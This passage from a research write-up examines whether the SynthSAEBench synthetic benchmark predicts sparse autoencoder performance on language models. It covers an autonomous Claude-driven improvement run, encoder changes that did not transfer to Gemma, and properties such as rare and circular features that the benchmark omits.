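Even the better tests can't always distinguish similar SAEs on a language model. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma, with three random seeds each. The versions differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers may therefore be able to confirm a large difference between SAE designs on language models, but not a small improvement found on synthetic data.

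### Improvements found on the benchmark

A stronger test of the benchmark is to use it to develop a better SAE and then try that SAE on a language model. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Claude repeatedly proposed a change, trained an SAE and wrote up the result, mostly on its own. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and then to 0.97, about the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

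One of the most important changes was to the encoder. After a first estimate of the latents, the new encoder calculates what the reconstruction missed and uses this to adjust them. Adjusting them once worked best. With more than three adjustments, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well, the same problem matching pursuit SAEs had.

Results on language models have been disappointing so far. At the strength that worked best on SynthSAEBench, the adjustment seemed to break SAEs on language models. With weaker adjustments, Chanin couldn't distinguish any improvement from noise. He thinks some of the other changes will probably help, but says testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing time.

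Chanin suspects that some of the high scores come from tuning the SAE too closely to one synthetic model. He plans to build a set of models with different properties, so that improvements have to work on more than one of them. A commenter who ran a similar project reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than the supervised probes' score, but hadn't tested the method on a language model either.

This comparison is more relevant to the benchmark's realism than the five earlier matches because the synthetic result came first. The tests on language models may be too noisy to detect a real improvement, so it isn't a clear failure. But an SAE can now almost solve the detection task on SynthSAEBench without any demonstrated benefit on language models, which makes it less likely that the benchmark includes all the main reasons SAEs struggle with real features.

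### What realistic generators leave out

The most important omission from the synthetic data may be the relationship between features' correlations and their directions. If overlapping directions in language models help to reconstruct correlated features, as they did in Prieto and colleagues' networks, an SAE that uses overlap may be picking up real relationships as well as noise. The explanation for matching pursuit's failure on SynthSAEBench might then apply only partly to Gemma.

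Costa and colleagues connect feature directions to hierarchy, but they set the geometry by hand. Researchers could instead train a network on features with realistic correlations and use the directions it learns. Prieto and colleagues' network already learns such directions for words, and researchers could test whether SAEs recover those words. That test would not show whether a language model's more abstract features have the same geometry.

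SynthSAEBench is also a poor test of whether SAEs find rare features. Its intended Zipf exponent is 0.5, compared with about 1 for SAE latents, so its feature frequencies fall more slowly with rank. With 4,096 latents, MCC averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so an SAE could score 1 while having no latent for the other 12,288 features. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a new design would find more of the rare concepts that the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet missed.

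Every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, so the benchmark has nothing like the circles that language models use to represent months and weekdays. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features but expect them to be hard to score. An SAE might cover a circle with seven latents or with 20, and we couldn't tell which is better by matching latents one-to-one with true directions.

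Dependence between neighbouring tokens may matter less for ordinary SAEs, because they encode each activation separately. But some directions in language models seem to track the current subject, and their meaning can change between documents. Synthetic data can't test whether an SAE would represent such directions sensibly if the generator draws every sample independently and gives every feature a fixed meaning.

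Adding these properties would require more settings whose true values are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They present SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test, arguing that an SAE design that fails when all features are linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. On this view, a high score is not meant to show that an SAE would work on real features.

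The argument holds only if the benchmark is no harder than a language model in ways that affect SAE performance. It may be harder in some respects. The researchers estimate that its features overlap more than trillions of features would at the width of a modern language model. Most of its parent features also almost never occur without a child, so their directions are hard to identify. An SAE could fail on the benchmark for either reason and still do well on a language model.

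A lower-bound test also can't justify choosing one imperfect design over another. All five designs fall short of perfect recovery on SynthSAEBench, so preferring Matryoshka SAEs for their higher scores assumes that the ranking carries over to language models. The separate experiments on Gemma and GPT-2 give that assumption some support for Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, but there is no comparable evidence yet for smaller differences between designs.
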